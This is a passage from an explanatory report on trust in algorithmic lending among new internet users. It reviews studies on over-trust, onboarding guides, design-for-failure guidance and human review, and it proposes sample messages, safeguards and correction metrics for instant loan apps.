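If inexperience with technology explained high trust, people with more experience and education would generally be more sceptical. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this idea on 1,921 people from 20 countries. Each participant read six low-stakes scenarios, such as restaurant or music recommendations, and six high-stakes ones, such as hiring, court decisions or priority for medical care. None involved a loan. Participants rated from 0 to 5 how likely they were to trust the algorithm and recommend it, and answered 14 questions on basic statistics.

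People who did better on the statistics questions trusted algorithms more than others did when the stakes were low, and less when the stakes were high. In the high-stakes scenarios, the statistical model predicted that someone who answered every question correctly would rate their trust about 0.6 points lower than someone who got every question wrong. The researchers suggest that people who understand statistics realise that an algorithm can be accurate on average and still fail in an important individual case. An applicant who assumes that a 95% accuracy rate makes their own refusal almost certainly correct does not understand this.

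Other results from the same study don't fit the idea that newcomers trust algorithms most. People who rated themselves as more familiar with algorithms, data and AI trusted algorithms more, by about 0.55 points for each extra point of familiarity. Differences between countries were much smaller, with Japan, the UK and the US scoring 0.12 to 0.24 points below Armenia, the baseline, and India almost level with it. Neither India nor Nigeria stood out as especially trusting once the researchers allowed for age, familiarity and other factors.

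This sample probably included few new internet users too. The researchers recruited participants through social media, the average age was 26, and nearly two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree. The 112 Indian participants had a median age of 19. In some scenarios, participants also imagined using the algorithm, for example to choose whom to interview for a job. People who are happy to use software to sort job applicants may still object to being sorted by it.

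Interviews suggest that regular chatbot users in both India and the United States also forgive AI errors. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reports interviews with people in the two countries who used chatbots at least once a week and followed the news. In both countries, users who got a wrong answer tended to correct the chatbot gently and carry on, but they did not show news media the same patience. Many took the presence of linked sources as proof that an answer was accurate and saw no need to open them. One American reasoned that checking was unnecessary because it was always possible.

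Many of the Indian interviewees turned to chatbots to escape bias in the mainstream media, which fits Kapania and colleagues' finding about bad institutions. Some thought a chatbot that drew on many sources must be neutral. But users in both countries tried harder to check answers with serious consequences, such as those about their legal rights, by consulting official sources or law firms. A loan applicant may be just as willing to check an important decision, but the lender offers nothing to check it against.

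Other groups in poorer countries distrust AI in finance. Amugongo and colleagues surveyed 157 people who had grown up in 25 African countries and had a professional or educational interest in AI. Of these, 119 agreed that AI would benefit everyone in society. Respondents trusted AI with weather, industry and languages but tended to distrust it when banks, employers or governments would use personal data to make decisions. More educated respondents were more likely to see reasons to worry about AI.

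Nine in ten respondents had a university degree, so they differ from new internet users in many ways besides their knowledge of AI. But the survey shows why a general question about trust in AI is a poor guide to trust in AI loan decisions. The same people would look enthusiastic if asked whether AI benefits society and wary if asked about banks. Of the 111 respondents who lived in Africa, 76 trusted AI that a local doctor or national hospital would use, compared with 16 of the 46 who worked abroad. Amugongo and colleagues think that trust in a known doctor may partly explain this difference. A small borrower usually has no such relationship with the company behind an app.

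Deference to AI also occurs among people who know a lot about computers. Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, surveyed 610 people in Italy, starting with computer science students who were asked to pass the questionnaire on. They use "algority" for the tendency to treat an algorithm as an authority where one might otherwise turn to a human expert. They asked whether respondents would prefer an AI or a human to judge their creditworthiness, a job interview or a criminal case. Respondents who trusted automation more were more inclined to defer to AI, particularly on criminal justice and on matching people to jobs. This is a correlation within one group of volunteers, so it can't show whether Italians defer more or less than new users in India.

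Some comparisons between rich and poor countries rest on very little data. Bokun and Chakraborty (2026), in *Trusting AI to increase productivity?*, report preliminary results on generative AI from 36 people, mainly in research and software development. The three people born and working in the Global South had the highest average trust, 0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.30 for people born and working elsewhere. If one of the three had answered one point lower throughout, the group's average would have dropped by a third of a point. Bokun and Chakraborty rightly warn against treating the gap as a real difference between regions.

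### High trust and proven over-trust

Researchers can show that people trust a system too much only by comparing what people believe about it with how it performs. Few of these studies could make that comparison. Okolo and colleagues used an app that did not exist, and both Kapania and colleagues' survey and Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues' experiment relied on imagined decisions. Whether a respondent who fully accepts AI loan approval is too trusting depends on how good the lender is.

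Some beliefs, however, are wrong whatever a system's error rate. Milella and Cabitza's questionnaire includes the statement that automated systems perform perfectly 100% of the time, and anyone who agrees with it is mistaken. So is anyone who thinks that an instant loan app looks only at their documents or that the lender has nothing to gain from the decision. Kapania and colleagues' interviews contain beliefs of this type, so they are stronger evidence of over-trust than the acceptance figures, even though they involve far fewer people. They also suggest that people may be more clearly mistaken about what loan apps do and whom they serve than about how often they err.

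For a more direct test, researchers could ask people whom a real lender has just refused how likely it is that the refusal was wrong. The lender would give loans to a random sample of refused applicants to see who repaid. If the lender in the earlier example did this for 100 people, about 29 would repay. An average estimate of 5% would be clear evidence of too much trust, and an average of 50% would be evidence of too little.

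The researchers would have to report the results separately for first-time borrowers, whose refusals are wrong 40% of the time in that example. If everyone guessed 29%, the group as a whole would look perfectly calibrated even though first-time borrowers still trusted the app too much. The lender would lose money on most of the 71 or so loans that went bad, so a regulator or research funder might have to cover the cost. The researchers would also need to make sure the study didn't leave borrowers with debts they can't repay.

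## The view that users' expectations should be corrected through onboarding

Many of the beliefs that Kapania and colleagues recorded are factual mistakes, such as the idea that a loan app only checks an applicant's documents. One remedy is to give people the facts before they need them. Supporters of this view want sceptics to learn what the system does well and enthusiasts to learn where it fails, so they aren't trying to raise or lower everyone's trust.

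The usual tool is an onboarding guide, which can cover the system's purpose, its error rate, what information it uses and how to get a mistake corrected. Supporters want users to see it early because people already have expectations when they first use a system. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people's general trust in automation shaped what they expected of an AI before they had any feedback on its work. The paper concludes that designers can't rely on use alone to correct these expectations.

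### What pathologists wanted to know

Much of the thinking about onboarding comes from medicine. In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the AI's known strengths and limitations, its point of view, and what its developers had optimised it for. They compared this to what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion, such as the standards those colleagues apply.

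*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes the guide the team then wrote. Its slides covered the training data, the experts who had labelled it, the information the AI did and did not use, and the AI's strengths and weaknesses compared with those of general pathologists. At first the developers couldn't answer some of the pathologists' questions. They didn't know how well the AI handled particular difficult kinds of tissue, because nobody had labelled the images that way, and their knowledge of its odder mistakes was scattered among several engineers.

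The pathologists couldn't turn standard performance figures into decisions, so the team wrote a rule. If a pathologist was unsure whether a cancer belonged in grade group 1 or 2, and the AI assigned it to group 1, the pathologist should consider the AI's answer carefully, because people tend to grade these cancers too severely.

In an eight-week study, twenty pathologists used the AI and received a short summary of the guide each week. Of the 17 who gave feedback at the end, nine mentioned the rule. Those nine were right on 78% of the cases they graded with AI help, compared with 72% for the other eight. Without AI help, the two groups were about equally accurate (71% and 69%). This suggests that the rule helped, but the researchers made the comparison only afterwards, and every pathologist had received the guide. Those who remembered the rule may have been paying more attention to the AI.

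A loan applicant could ask the same questions the pathologists asked. Honest answers would include that the model serves the lender and that its makers designed it to limit bad loans.

### Accuracy statements, examples and control

Few borrowers will sit through a set of slides. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested guides that people looked at for about 15 seconds on average. Their AI assistant found and highlighted meeting requests in emails. In a pretest, people expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% to make sure it would disappoint.

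They tried three types of guide. The first was an accuracy statement, shown as a half-filled gauge with the figure 50%. The second showed four example sentences with the assistant's estimate of how likely each was to be a meeting request, including one apparent mistake. The third was a slider that let users choose between fewer highlights, at the risk of missing requests, and more highlights, at the risk of false alarms.

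In the first experiment, people who had seen the accuracy statement estimated the assistant's accuracy at 68%, compared with 79% for those who had not. The statement gave the true figure, but it closed only about two-fifths of the gap between people's estimates and the assistant's actual accuracy. People who saw the examples felt that they understood the assistant better, but nobody tested whether they did.

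In the second experiment, 325 people worked through 20 emails with the assistant's help. Both versions of the assistant handled ten emails wrongly, but one missed two requests and raised eight false alarms, while the other missed eight and raised two. People estimated that the first version was 71% accurate and the second 58%. Kocielnik and colleagues think this is because a false highlight is easy to ignore, whereas a missed request has to be found and scheduled by hand. An overall accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. The distinction matters for loans too, because a wrongful rejection and a wrongful approval harm the applicant in different ways.

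The guides raised acceptance from 4.6 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale for the version that missed many requests. They did not significantly change acceptance of the other version or how well people handled the emails.

Acceptance is an odd measure of success if the concern is that users trust AI too much. Of the three guides, the slider raised acceptance most clearly, although the researchers had apparently fixed the assistant's mistakes in advance, so the setting people chose had no effect on them. A lender could do the same by giving applicants switches to "choose" which data count, without connecting the switches to the model. Onboarding can therefore be used to raise trust as easily as to correct it.

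People's first impressions of an AI system also differ. For *First impressions of a financial AI assistant* (2023), 127 people recruited through a university campus in Austria watched a two-minute video about a fictional banking assistant and described it in their own words. Of the 36 who trusted it, 46% used words about usefulness and 6% used words about danger. Among the 62 who distrusted it, the figures were 15% and 30%. The researchers suggest explaining how the assistant works to people who distrust it and explaining its risks to people who trust it, but they did not test either approach.

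People who trusted the assistant also rated it as easier to understand than those who didn't, although both groups had seen much the same video. A lender therefore has to check whether a guide has worked by asking a question that has a right answer, rather than by asking people if they understood it.

### Does knowing the weaknesses help?

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) reports an experiment in which people looked for an AI's errors themselves. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right about eight reviews in ten. Between two rounds of ten reviews, most of them debugged the AI on eight more. They adjusted the words the AI had highlighted as signs of a genuine or fake review, marked whether its advice was right, and then saw the correct answer.

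Participants' accuracy fell from 67% to 63% after the exercise, so it did not make them better judges of the AI. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time before the exercise and 28% afterwards. Among those who saw the AI's worst cases first, the figure dropped from 39% to 29%, although the order of the cases had no statistically significant effect. He and colleagues warn designers not to give users a bad first impression by starting with a system's weaknesses.

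The warning may not apply to new internet users. These participants already trusted the AI too little, since they guessed that it was right on about six in ten reviews. The debugging exercise was also misleading because the AI was wrong in half of the cases, so an attentive participant would have learned an error rate of 50% when the true rate was 20%. A loan app's guide could mislead users in the same way if it consisted mainly of horror stories, but a guide that gave the correct error rate would be less likely to.

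More recent experiments give onboarding only modest support. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to rate an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Everyone got a long introduction. One group then saw no examples, while three others saw examples of confident assessments, unconfident assessments, or one of each. A fifth group also learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could change the AI's result completely.

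The AI's confidence in the examples made no difference to how well people's trust matched its performance. Only the group that learned about the rotated and blurred photographs differed from the group without examples, and only on some measures. On average, the onboarding version explained about 3% of the variation in how well people's trust in each assessment was calibrated, while the set of 15 cases they happened to see explained about 31%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases matter more than the onboarding. The comparison somewhat exaggerates this, because the calibration score measures the gap between a person's trust and the AI's performance, usually on that same set of cases. The score would therefore vary between sets even if people ignored what they saw. For the trust ratings themselves, the onboarding version and the set of cases explained similar shares of the variation,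 5% and 6%.

It may also be easier to teach people how often a system fails than where it fails. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people who saw an AI make more errors used it less, but whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference to how much they used it.

Guides can also make people too cautious. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 people worked with an AI on a simulated surveillance mission. Some read about the AI first, some trained with it and some did neither. Those who read about it found good ways of working with it fastest, but avoided risks so much that they missed high scores.

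A one-line warning is easier to provide than a guide but probably less effective. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a trial with 400 people of three ways to reduce over-reliance, including a permanent disclaimer. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally didn't help people tell when to rely on the AI. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that some users take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. Most of the health workers Okolo and colleagues interviewed trusted the fictional app despite the warning in its video.

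Users seem to prefer specific instructions to general warnings. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) disliked phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred ones that told them what to do, such as "double-check for accuracy". Applicants who are refused a loan can't double-check the decision, so the equivalent is to tell them how to ask for a review.

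### A sample guide for a loan app

The guide below is for the invented lender described earlier, which is wrong about four in ten of the first-time borrowers it turns down. Each message appears when the applicant has to make a decision. No message takes longer than 15 seconds to say, which is just under 40 words at an ordinary speaking speed of 150 words a minute.

| Screen | What the applicant sees and hears | Belief it corrects |
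|---|---|---|
| 1. Before applying | A computer program decides about this loan, not a person. It compares you with people who borrowed before and guesses whether you will repay. It works for the lender. | The app applies fixed rules and is neutral |
| 2. Before the permission requests | The program uses your location, your type of phone and messages from your bank. It does not need your photos or contacts. If your family uses this phone, it may mix up their information with yours. | Only documents count |
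| 3. With a refusal | The program refused this loan. It makes mistakes. Of every ten first-time borrowers it refuses, about four would have repaid. | A refusal is almost certainly right |
| 4. Next | This does not prove that you are unreliable or that you filled in the form wrongly. Another lender may decide differently. | It must be my fault |
| 5. Next | If you earn regularly and have no unpaid loans, ask for a person to check. Press the green button or call this free number within seven days. Asking will not harm your next application. | Nothing can be done |
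| With an offer, in place of screens 3 to 5 | You will receive 3,750 rupees. You must pay back 5,750 rupees by 15 March. The program has not checked whether you can afford it. | An offer means I can afford the loan |

Every sentence has to be true of the lender that uses it. A lender that does read contacts must say so on screen 2, and screen 5 does more harm than good if nobody answers the telephone. The amounts in the last row are for a loan of 5,000 rupees, with a quarter deducted in fees and interest of 15%.

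Screen 3 gives the error rate for refusals of first-time borrowers, not the lender's overall accuracy. Applicants don't have to believe the figure fully for it to help. Suppose an applicant thinks 5% of refusals are wrong and is then told that the true share is 40%. If the message closes two-fifths of the gap, as the accuracy statement did for the email assistant, the applicant's estimate rises to 19%. That is still too low, but it is above the 10% at which contesting becomes worthwhile in the earlier calculation.

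The guide gives the error rate only after a refusal because giving it earlier could make people trust the app too little. If the guide persuades a fifth of refused applicants to ask for a review, 20 of the 100 wrongly refused people will ask, and ten will get their loans. If the same message appeared before the application and deterred 2% of the 700 people who would repay, 14 would not apply. The app would have approved 12 of them, so good borrowers would lose more loans than they gained. After a refusal, the message can no longer deter anyone from that application. Someone who now thinks that 80% of refusals are wrong will ask for a review, just as someone who correctly thinks 40% are wrong will.

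The first sentence of screen 5 follows the pathologists' rule. It asks applicants to consider the refusal together with something they know about themselves that may be missing from the model's data. The lender would have to check in its own records that people with regular earnings and no unpaid loans are among those it wrongly refuses most often. Explaining why the model refused this particular applicant is a separate task.

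### Spoken languages, low literacy and shared phones

A guide for new internet users has to work for people who don't read easily. Ramesh and colleagues interviewed borrowers in Kannada, Tamil, Hindi and English, and a lender that operates across India would need many more languages. Recorded speech with a large replay button is a better starting point than translated text. The recordings should use the words people say when they talk about money, which a literal translation from English may miss.

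The app should use pictures instead of percentages. Screen 3 could show ten people whom the lender refused and highlight four of them as the voice counts. A researcher could test this by asking listeners how many of the ten would have repaid, and then what they would do after a refusal, in their own words. If many say they would correct the form and apply again, screen 4 has failed.

Onboarding on shared phones needs other changes. Most apps show a guide once per phone, so if a son skips it, his mother won't see it when she applies later. A loan app should show the guide to each new applicant and ask whether they are the phone's main user. If not, the lender could offer to decide on other evidence, such as the applicant's own bank records.

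Spoken messages create a privacy problem. Borrowers told Ramesh and colleagues that they valued instant loans partly because the apps protected their privacy and dignity, and playing a refusal aloud where others can hear it undermines both. The app should play the message only when the applicant taps a button, and also offer it as a phone call at a time the applicant chooses.

Sometimes the applicant never touches the screen. When a shopkeeper installs the app, as one did for the tailor in Popuri and colleagues' study, the guide reaches the shopkeeper instead of the borrower. The lender could call the borrower before paying out the loan and play the offer message in her language, but this won't work if the shopkeeper also answers the phone. A printed card with the review number is easier to pass on, provided someone reads it to her. The onboarding experiments described here tested none of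 these adaptations, since their participants read the guides on a screen or watched a video.

### Hurried applicants and lenders who don't know

The people in these experiments were also far better educated than many new internet users. Two-thirds of Ventura and colleagues' participants had a degree, and the participants in Kocielnik and colleagues' study rated their own skill with technology at 6.4 out of 7. In *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) study how to introduce AI to people without a technical background, but they interviewed 12 health professionals and four students of medicine and health.

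Most participants could also ignore the AI when they disagreed with it. A guide can help loan applicants only with the few choices they have, such as whether to share data or contest a refusal.

Even paid participants overlook guides. In Kocielnik and colleagues' first experiment, 23% failed a question about what they had seen on the previous page, and the researchers left them out of the results. In a real loan app, those people would still be applying for loans, and there would probably be more of them, because borrowers are often in a hurry. All 29 people whom Ramesh and colleagues interviewed had lost a large part of their income during the pandemic, and the promise of immediate money was part of what drew them to the apps.

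Moving the messages to the moment of decision helps, because applicants are more likely to listen to a message about a refusal they have just received. But if the rent is due tomorrow, a review that takes a week may come too late. If the delay reduces the value of the loan from 2,000 rupees to 500, the expected benefit of contesting falls to about 74 rupees at the average error rate of 29%. That is less than the 100 rupees it costs to contest, so even an applicant with correct expectations has no reason to ask for a review.

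The lender may not know the number on screen 3 if it has never lent to a sample of the people it would normally refuse. Publishing the share of refusals that it reverses on review would understate the error rate. In the example, reviews catch half of the wrongful rejections, so even if everyone asked for one, the lender would reverse only 50 of 340 refusals, or 15%, which is about half the true error rate. A lender that has never measured its wrongful rejections should say so on the screen instead of giving a number.

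Lenders also have a reason not to publish how many of their refusals of first-time borrowers are wrong. A lender that admits to four in ten will look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing, even if the competitor's model is less accurate. A regulator could address this by requiring every lender to measure and publish the figure in the same way.

Having to write the guide could itself do some good. The developers in Cai and colleagues' study began labelling difficult types of tissue partly because of the pathologists' questions, and they adjusted the model to miss fewer tumours after learning how much the pathologists worried about missing them. A lender that had to fill in screen 3 would at least find out how many good borrowers it turns away. But it would have less reason than the medical team to change its model, because the harm from those refusals falls on the applicants.

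## The view that systems should be made safe for people who trust them too much

An onboarding guide protects only the applicants who hear it, believe it and act on it. Ramesh and colleagues recommend that designers plan for an AI system's failures on the assumption that users trust it highly.

Under design for failure, the lender looks for errors itself, so nobody's trust in the system has to change. In the invented example, the onboarding guide led to the correction of ten of the 100 wrongful refusals. If the lender instead reviews all 340 refusals, reviews of the same quality correct 50, whether applicants think 5% or 80% of refusals are wrong.

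### Amershi's case for planning to fail

Ramesh and colleagues cite a 2020 talk by Microsoft researcher Saleema Amershi. According to MIT CSAIL's abstract, *Toward Responsible AI by Planning to Fail*, the talk concerns AI failures that are "inherent and unavoidable". In a Microsoft Research podcast (2020), Amershi explained that a model will always make some mistakes because it simplifies the world, and that developers can only decide which kind it should make less often.

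Amershi's example is face recognition that controls access to an account. Letting a stranger in is worse than locking the owner out, so developers should set a strict threshold. Some owners will then fail the check, so designers have to give them a way in that doesn't use face recognition. Amershi also wants teams to reserve time and money for such problems. She calls them failures because, in her experience, teams give an "issue" low priority but won't release a product with a "failure".

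Amershi also counts unrealistic expectations as a failure, for example when a doctor relies on a system that is less capable than the doctor thinks. She doesn't expect documentation to help, because nobody reads it, and prefers to show people examples and give them controls. She and Kocielnik tested both on the email assistant, where the controls raised acceptance. In the podcast she also says people with some control are more accepting when a system breaks down. That may be welcome in an email program, but a borrower who accepts a wrongful refusal more calmly is less likely to get the loan.

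Amershi also wants users to be able to recognise errors and override the system. Loan applicants can rarely do either, so Ramesh and colleagues' recommendation requires more of a lender than Amershi's examples do.

### Microsoft's and Google's guidelines on errors

Microsoft's *HAX Design Library* lists 18 of the guidelines for human-AI interaction that the company published in 2019. Guideline 9 tells designers to "support efficient correction", such as by letting people undo an automatic action. Guideline 11 tells them to make clear why the system did what it did. Both mainly help people who already suspect a mistake. Undoing is also harder with loans than with email, because a borrower who has spent an unaffordable loan can't simply give it back.

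Another instruction, "scope services when in doubt", is more useful for people who trust too much. The *AI Design Pattern Catalog* explains it as asking for clarification or offering a reduced service. When its system is unsure, a lender could offer a smaller loan or pass the case to a person, and the applicant wouldn't need to notice anything.

Under newer guidance, Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, a product that scores 0 or 1 on preventing over-reliance fails the assessment regardless of its overall score. The guidance also recommends user feedback as one of the most direct ways to find harm at scale, but feedback will miss a lot of harm to borrowers who blame themselves.

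*Errors + Graceful Failure*, a chapter by Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team, deals with this problem more directly. It describes "background errors", which neither the user nor the system notices, such as a wrong search result that looks right to the person searching. Because users won't report these errors, developers need a separate quality assurance process to look for them. The chapter also treats financial decisions as high-stakes. Many applicants for instant loans are novices and short of time, and the chapter says that either condition makes errors riskier.

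The chapter is from Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019), which the team updated in May 2021. Google mentioned a further update in 2024, in its generative AI session *People-centered AI*. Under the newer principles, copied in Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025), developers should prepare safeguards for different levels of risk.

Some of Google's advice would be risky in lending. When a system works as intended but users see an error, the chapter suggests either changing the system or adjusting the onboarding so that users expect the behaviour. A lender whose model rejects good borrowers to limit losses could say that the model works as intended, and choose the cheaper option of changing what applicants expect. Publishing a guideline also doesn't mean that products follow it. Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues note in *Investigating How Practitioners Use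 Human-AI Guidelines* (2023) that few researchers have studied how practitioners use such guides.

### Safe defaults and messages for five loan failures

One borrower in Ramesh and colleagues' study was confident that she was creditworthy. When an app refused her without explanation, she decided she must have made a typing mistake. A message that does not state the cause invites this kind of self-blame, so the messages below state what the lender's system did and what the lender will do next.

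| Failure | Safe default | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | Pause the application and leave out the doubtful data | Two of our records about you don't match. We are checking them. You don't need to apply again. |
| A relevant fact ignored | Pass the case to a person | Our program doesn't know enough about your work to decide. Someone will call today with two questions. |
| Failed identity check | Save the application and offer a check without face recognition | Our camera check didn't work. This can happen with some phones or in poor light. You can show your card to a person instead. |
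| Wrongful rejection by the model | Review the refusal and don't report it to other lenders | Our program refused this loan, but it makes mistakes, so a person is checking. Your form is complete. |
| Wrongful approval | Stop penalties and offers of new loans | We may have lent you more than you can afford. We have stopped the daily penalty. Call this free number to agree on smaller payments. |

The fourth message has to go to everyone the model refuses, because the lender can't tell at that point which refusals are wrong. The lender can truthfully say that the form is complete only if the software has checked it first.

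### Wrong data, missing facts and failed identity checks

A lender can find much of its wrong data by comparing sources. It can check whether the tax number belongs to the name on the form, and whether the stated income roughly matches the deposits in the applicant's bank messages. If the messages show two different salaries, two people may be sharing the phone. For typing mistakes, Google PAIR suggests comparing an entry with the expected answers and asking whether the user meant one of them. The app should do this before the application goes to the model.

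Other data errors become visible only when many applications are compared. Suppose a bank changes the wording of its text messages, and the app starts to read salaries as outgoing payments. Each affected applicant sees an ordinary refusal, but the lender would see refusals jump among that bank's customers. The lender should then correct the data, rerun every affected decision and contact the applicants, including those who never complained. Google PAIR's *Be accountable for errors* similarly recommends changing the product so that other users don't have the same problem.

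A missing fact is harder to find because all the recorded data may be correct. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a study of German lending by an internet research institute in Berlin, describes a traffic-light system in which green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the case to a risk analyst. One adviser recalled parents on parental leave whom he had thought ineligible for a mortgage until a colleague told him to process the case by hand.

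Reviewing only yellow cases won't catch every missing fact. A system that has no information about parental leave may refuse an applicant with high confidence because their income has fallen sharply. The lender also needs to call a random sample of people with clear refusals and ask about their circumstances. If it finds, for example, that the model often refuses farm workers between harvests, it can ask every applicant about seasonal work and reopen the earlier refusals.

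The identity check can follow Amershi's example closely. An impostor who passes could leave a stranger with a debt, so a strict threshold is justified as long as people have another way to prove their identity. People may have reason to fear the camera check. One of Ramesh and colleagues' interviewees, who identified as dark-skinned, talked about lightening their face with a photo app in case the technology worked less well for them.

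Someone who fails the check may give up. The lender should therefore count how many people abandon their applications at the camera, compare the rates across phone models and regions, and test the check on volunteers with different skin tones. It can let people who dropped out finish their saved applications on a video call or at a local shop. A failed check shouldn't count against them in the credit model, since it may only mean that the room was dark.

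### Wrongful rejections by the model

Sometimes a lender refuses an applicant who would have repaid, even though the data are correct and the model used every fact available to it. The lender can't identify these errors from its records, so its quality control should permanently include lending to a random sample of refused applicants, as described earlier.

The sample has to be fairly large. If 29 of 100 sampled borrowers repay, the standard error is √(0.29 × 0.71 / 100), or about 4.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong refusals is roughly 20% to 38%. Narrowing the interval to three percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 880 loans. A large lender could make that many over a few months. Small lenders might have to pool their results, and every lender would need a separate sample of first-time borrowers.

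Small test loans, like the 500 rupees that some apps already offer new borrowers, would limit the harm to people who can't repay. But a person who can repay 500 rupees may not manage 5,000, so the lender would have to raise the amount gradually or accept that its estimate applies only to small loans. The lender should not charge penalties on these loans or send collectors, because the borrowers are helping it test its model.

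When the sample shows that the model often wrongly rejects a certain group of people, the lender can offer loans to similar applicants from recent weeks and retrain the model with the new repayment records. Without such a sample, the lender would train the next model only on people the last one approved.

### Wrongful approvals and recurring debt

Wrongful approvals can be invisible too. Bad loans appear in the lender's accounts, but a customer who repays with money borrowed elsewhere looks reliable to that lender. One borrower told Ramesh and colleagues that an app kept raising the credit limit and that it was easy to accept each new loan in a hurry. This borrower repaid the app with money from friends, repaid the friends with a loan from another app, and at one point had loans from four apps.

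Debt grows quickly when a borrower repays one loan with another. On the terms described earlier, a borrower receives 3,750 rupees of a 5,000-rupee loan and owes 5,750. To get 5,750 rupees from a second app on the same terms, they must borrow 7,667 and will owe 8,817. Each further loan multiplies the debt by 1.15 / 0.75, or about 1.53. After the third loan, the borrower owes 13,519 rupees but has had only the original 3,750 to spend.

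Apps that read a borrower's financial text messages could check them for repayments made with a new loan. Other signs of this are repeated requests for more time and a new application within days of a repayment. Once a lender sees this pattern, it should stop raising the limit, freeze penalties and agree on payments that fit the borrower's income. If the records the lender had at the time clearly showed that the borrower couldn't afford the original loan, it should also refund its charges and correct any damage to the borrower's credit score. Whether the law requires any of this is a broader question about the relationship between lender and borrower.

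A waiting period might prevent some of these debts. The borrower with four loans had accepted offers in a hurry, and others described borrowing at midnight. But people also use these loans to buy food or pay school fees, so a delay before the first loan could do real harm. A delay before a higher limit takes effect would be better, because a borrower who has just repaid a loan is less likely to face an emergency when the app offers a larger one.

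The interviews give a reason to try a delay but can't show whether it works. A lender could test this by making a random half of its borrowers wait a day before they can use a higher limit, then comparing the two groups' debts after six months. The comparison would have to include debts to other lenders. If borrowers used the day to find another app, the lender's own records would show less debt even though its customers owed as much as before.

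### Human review of loan decisions

Several of these safeguards rely on a person to catch the model's errors. *The Power of Disagreement* reports a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The researchers varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. Joint decisions were better than those made by people or the algorithm alone, although the size of the benefit differed among the four conditions.

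Tian Lu of Arizona State University, one of the researchers, described the results in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026). The algorithm was already highly accurate, and the benefit came from a fairly small number of cases in which people corrected it. Collaboration between people and the algorithm reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals.

Evaluators were most likely to disagree at the right time when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict its recommendation. This might happen if it recommended refusing a loan but listed steady wages and repaid loans among its main reasons. Seeing the reasons made the evaluators' disagreements more accurate but not much more frequent. A lender that wants to copy this should show reviewers the model's reasons and draw their attention to inconsistent ones. Too much disagreement made decisions worse, so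 telling reviewers to be sceptical of everything would probably do harm.

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, a related experiment with a large Asian microloan company, human evaluators reduced defaults compared with the machine alone when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations. Fewer defaults mean fewer wrongful approvals, but the default rate does not count people the lender wrongly refused.

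Reviewers can also make decisions worse. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese lender to small businesses. Its AI model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much and on what terms. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with their estimate of what the AI's recommended terms would have earned.

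On average, the officers increased profit. They did better when they used facts that are hard to put into a database, such as whether relatives would support the borrower or why the business's cash flow looked odd. They did worse when they came from the same town as the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working at the busiest hours. These results concern profit on approved loans, so they don't show how often officers rescued good applicants. The loans were for several hundred thousand yuan, so half an hour of an officer's time cost little by comparison. On a loan of 5,000 rupees, it could cost more than the lender earns.

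### Measuring corrections instead of trust

A lender that designs for failure needs to know how many of its errors it corrects and how much the rest cost people. The table compares two policies in the invented example. Under the first, the lender reviews only the fifth of refused applicants who ask, and under the second it reviews every refusal. Reviewers correct half of the wrongful refusals they see and mistakenly approve 5% of the people the model was right to refuse. A wrongly refused person spends 100 rupees to ask for a review and loses 2,000 rupees if nobody corrects the decision.

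| | Review on request | Review of every refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals reviewed | 68 | 340 |
| Wrongful rejections corrected | 10 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| New wrongful approvals | 2 or 3 | 12 |
| Average loss per wrongful rejection | 1,820 rupees | 1,000 rupees |

Applicants might give both lenders the same trust score, because most people who are wrongly rejected don't know it, but the lenders differ clearly in the share of errors corrected. The table includes the third row because a lender could correct every wrongful rejection by approving everyone. Vector Institute's *Principles in Action* recommends tracking several measures for this reason, including "counter metrics" that reveal the harm done by improving another measure.

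When a lender wrongly approves a loan, the borrower's loss depends on how early the lender steps in. In the debt example, the borrower owes 2,000 rupees in charges if the lender steps in before the second loan, and 9,769 rupees after three loans.

The share corrected is only as reliable as the estimate of how many errors there are. If a lender estimates from a sample of 100 test loans that between 20% and 38% of its refusals were wrong, that means between 68 and 129 wrong refusals. Its 50 corrections could be from 39% to 74% of the total. A lender could also improve its score by refusing more good borrowers at first and reversing those decisions later, so it should publish its initial error rate as well.

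### Cost, delay and corrupt reviewers

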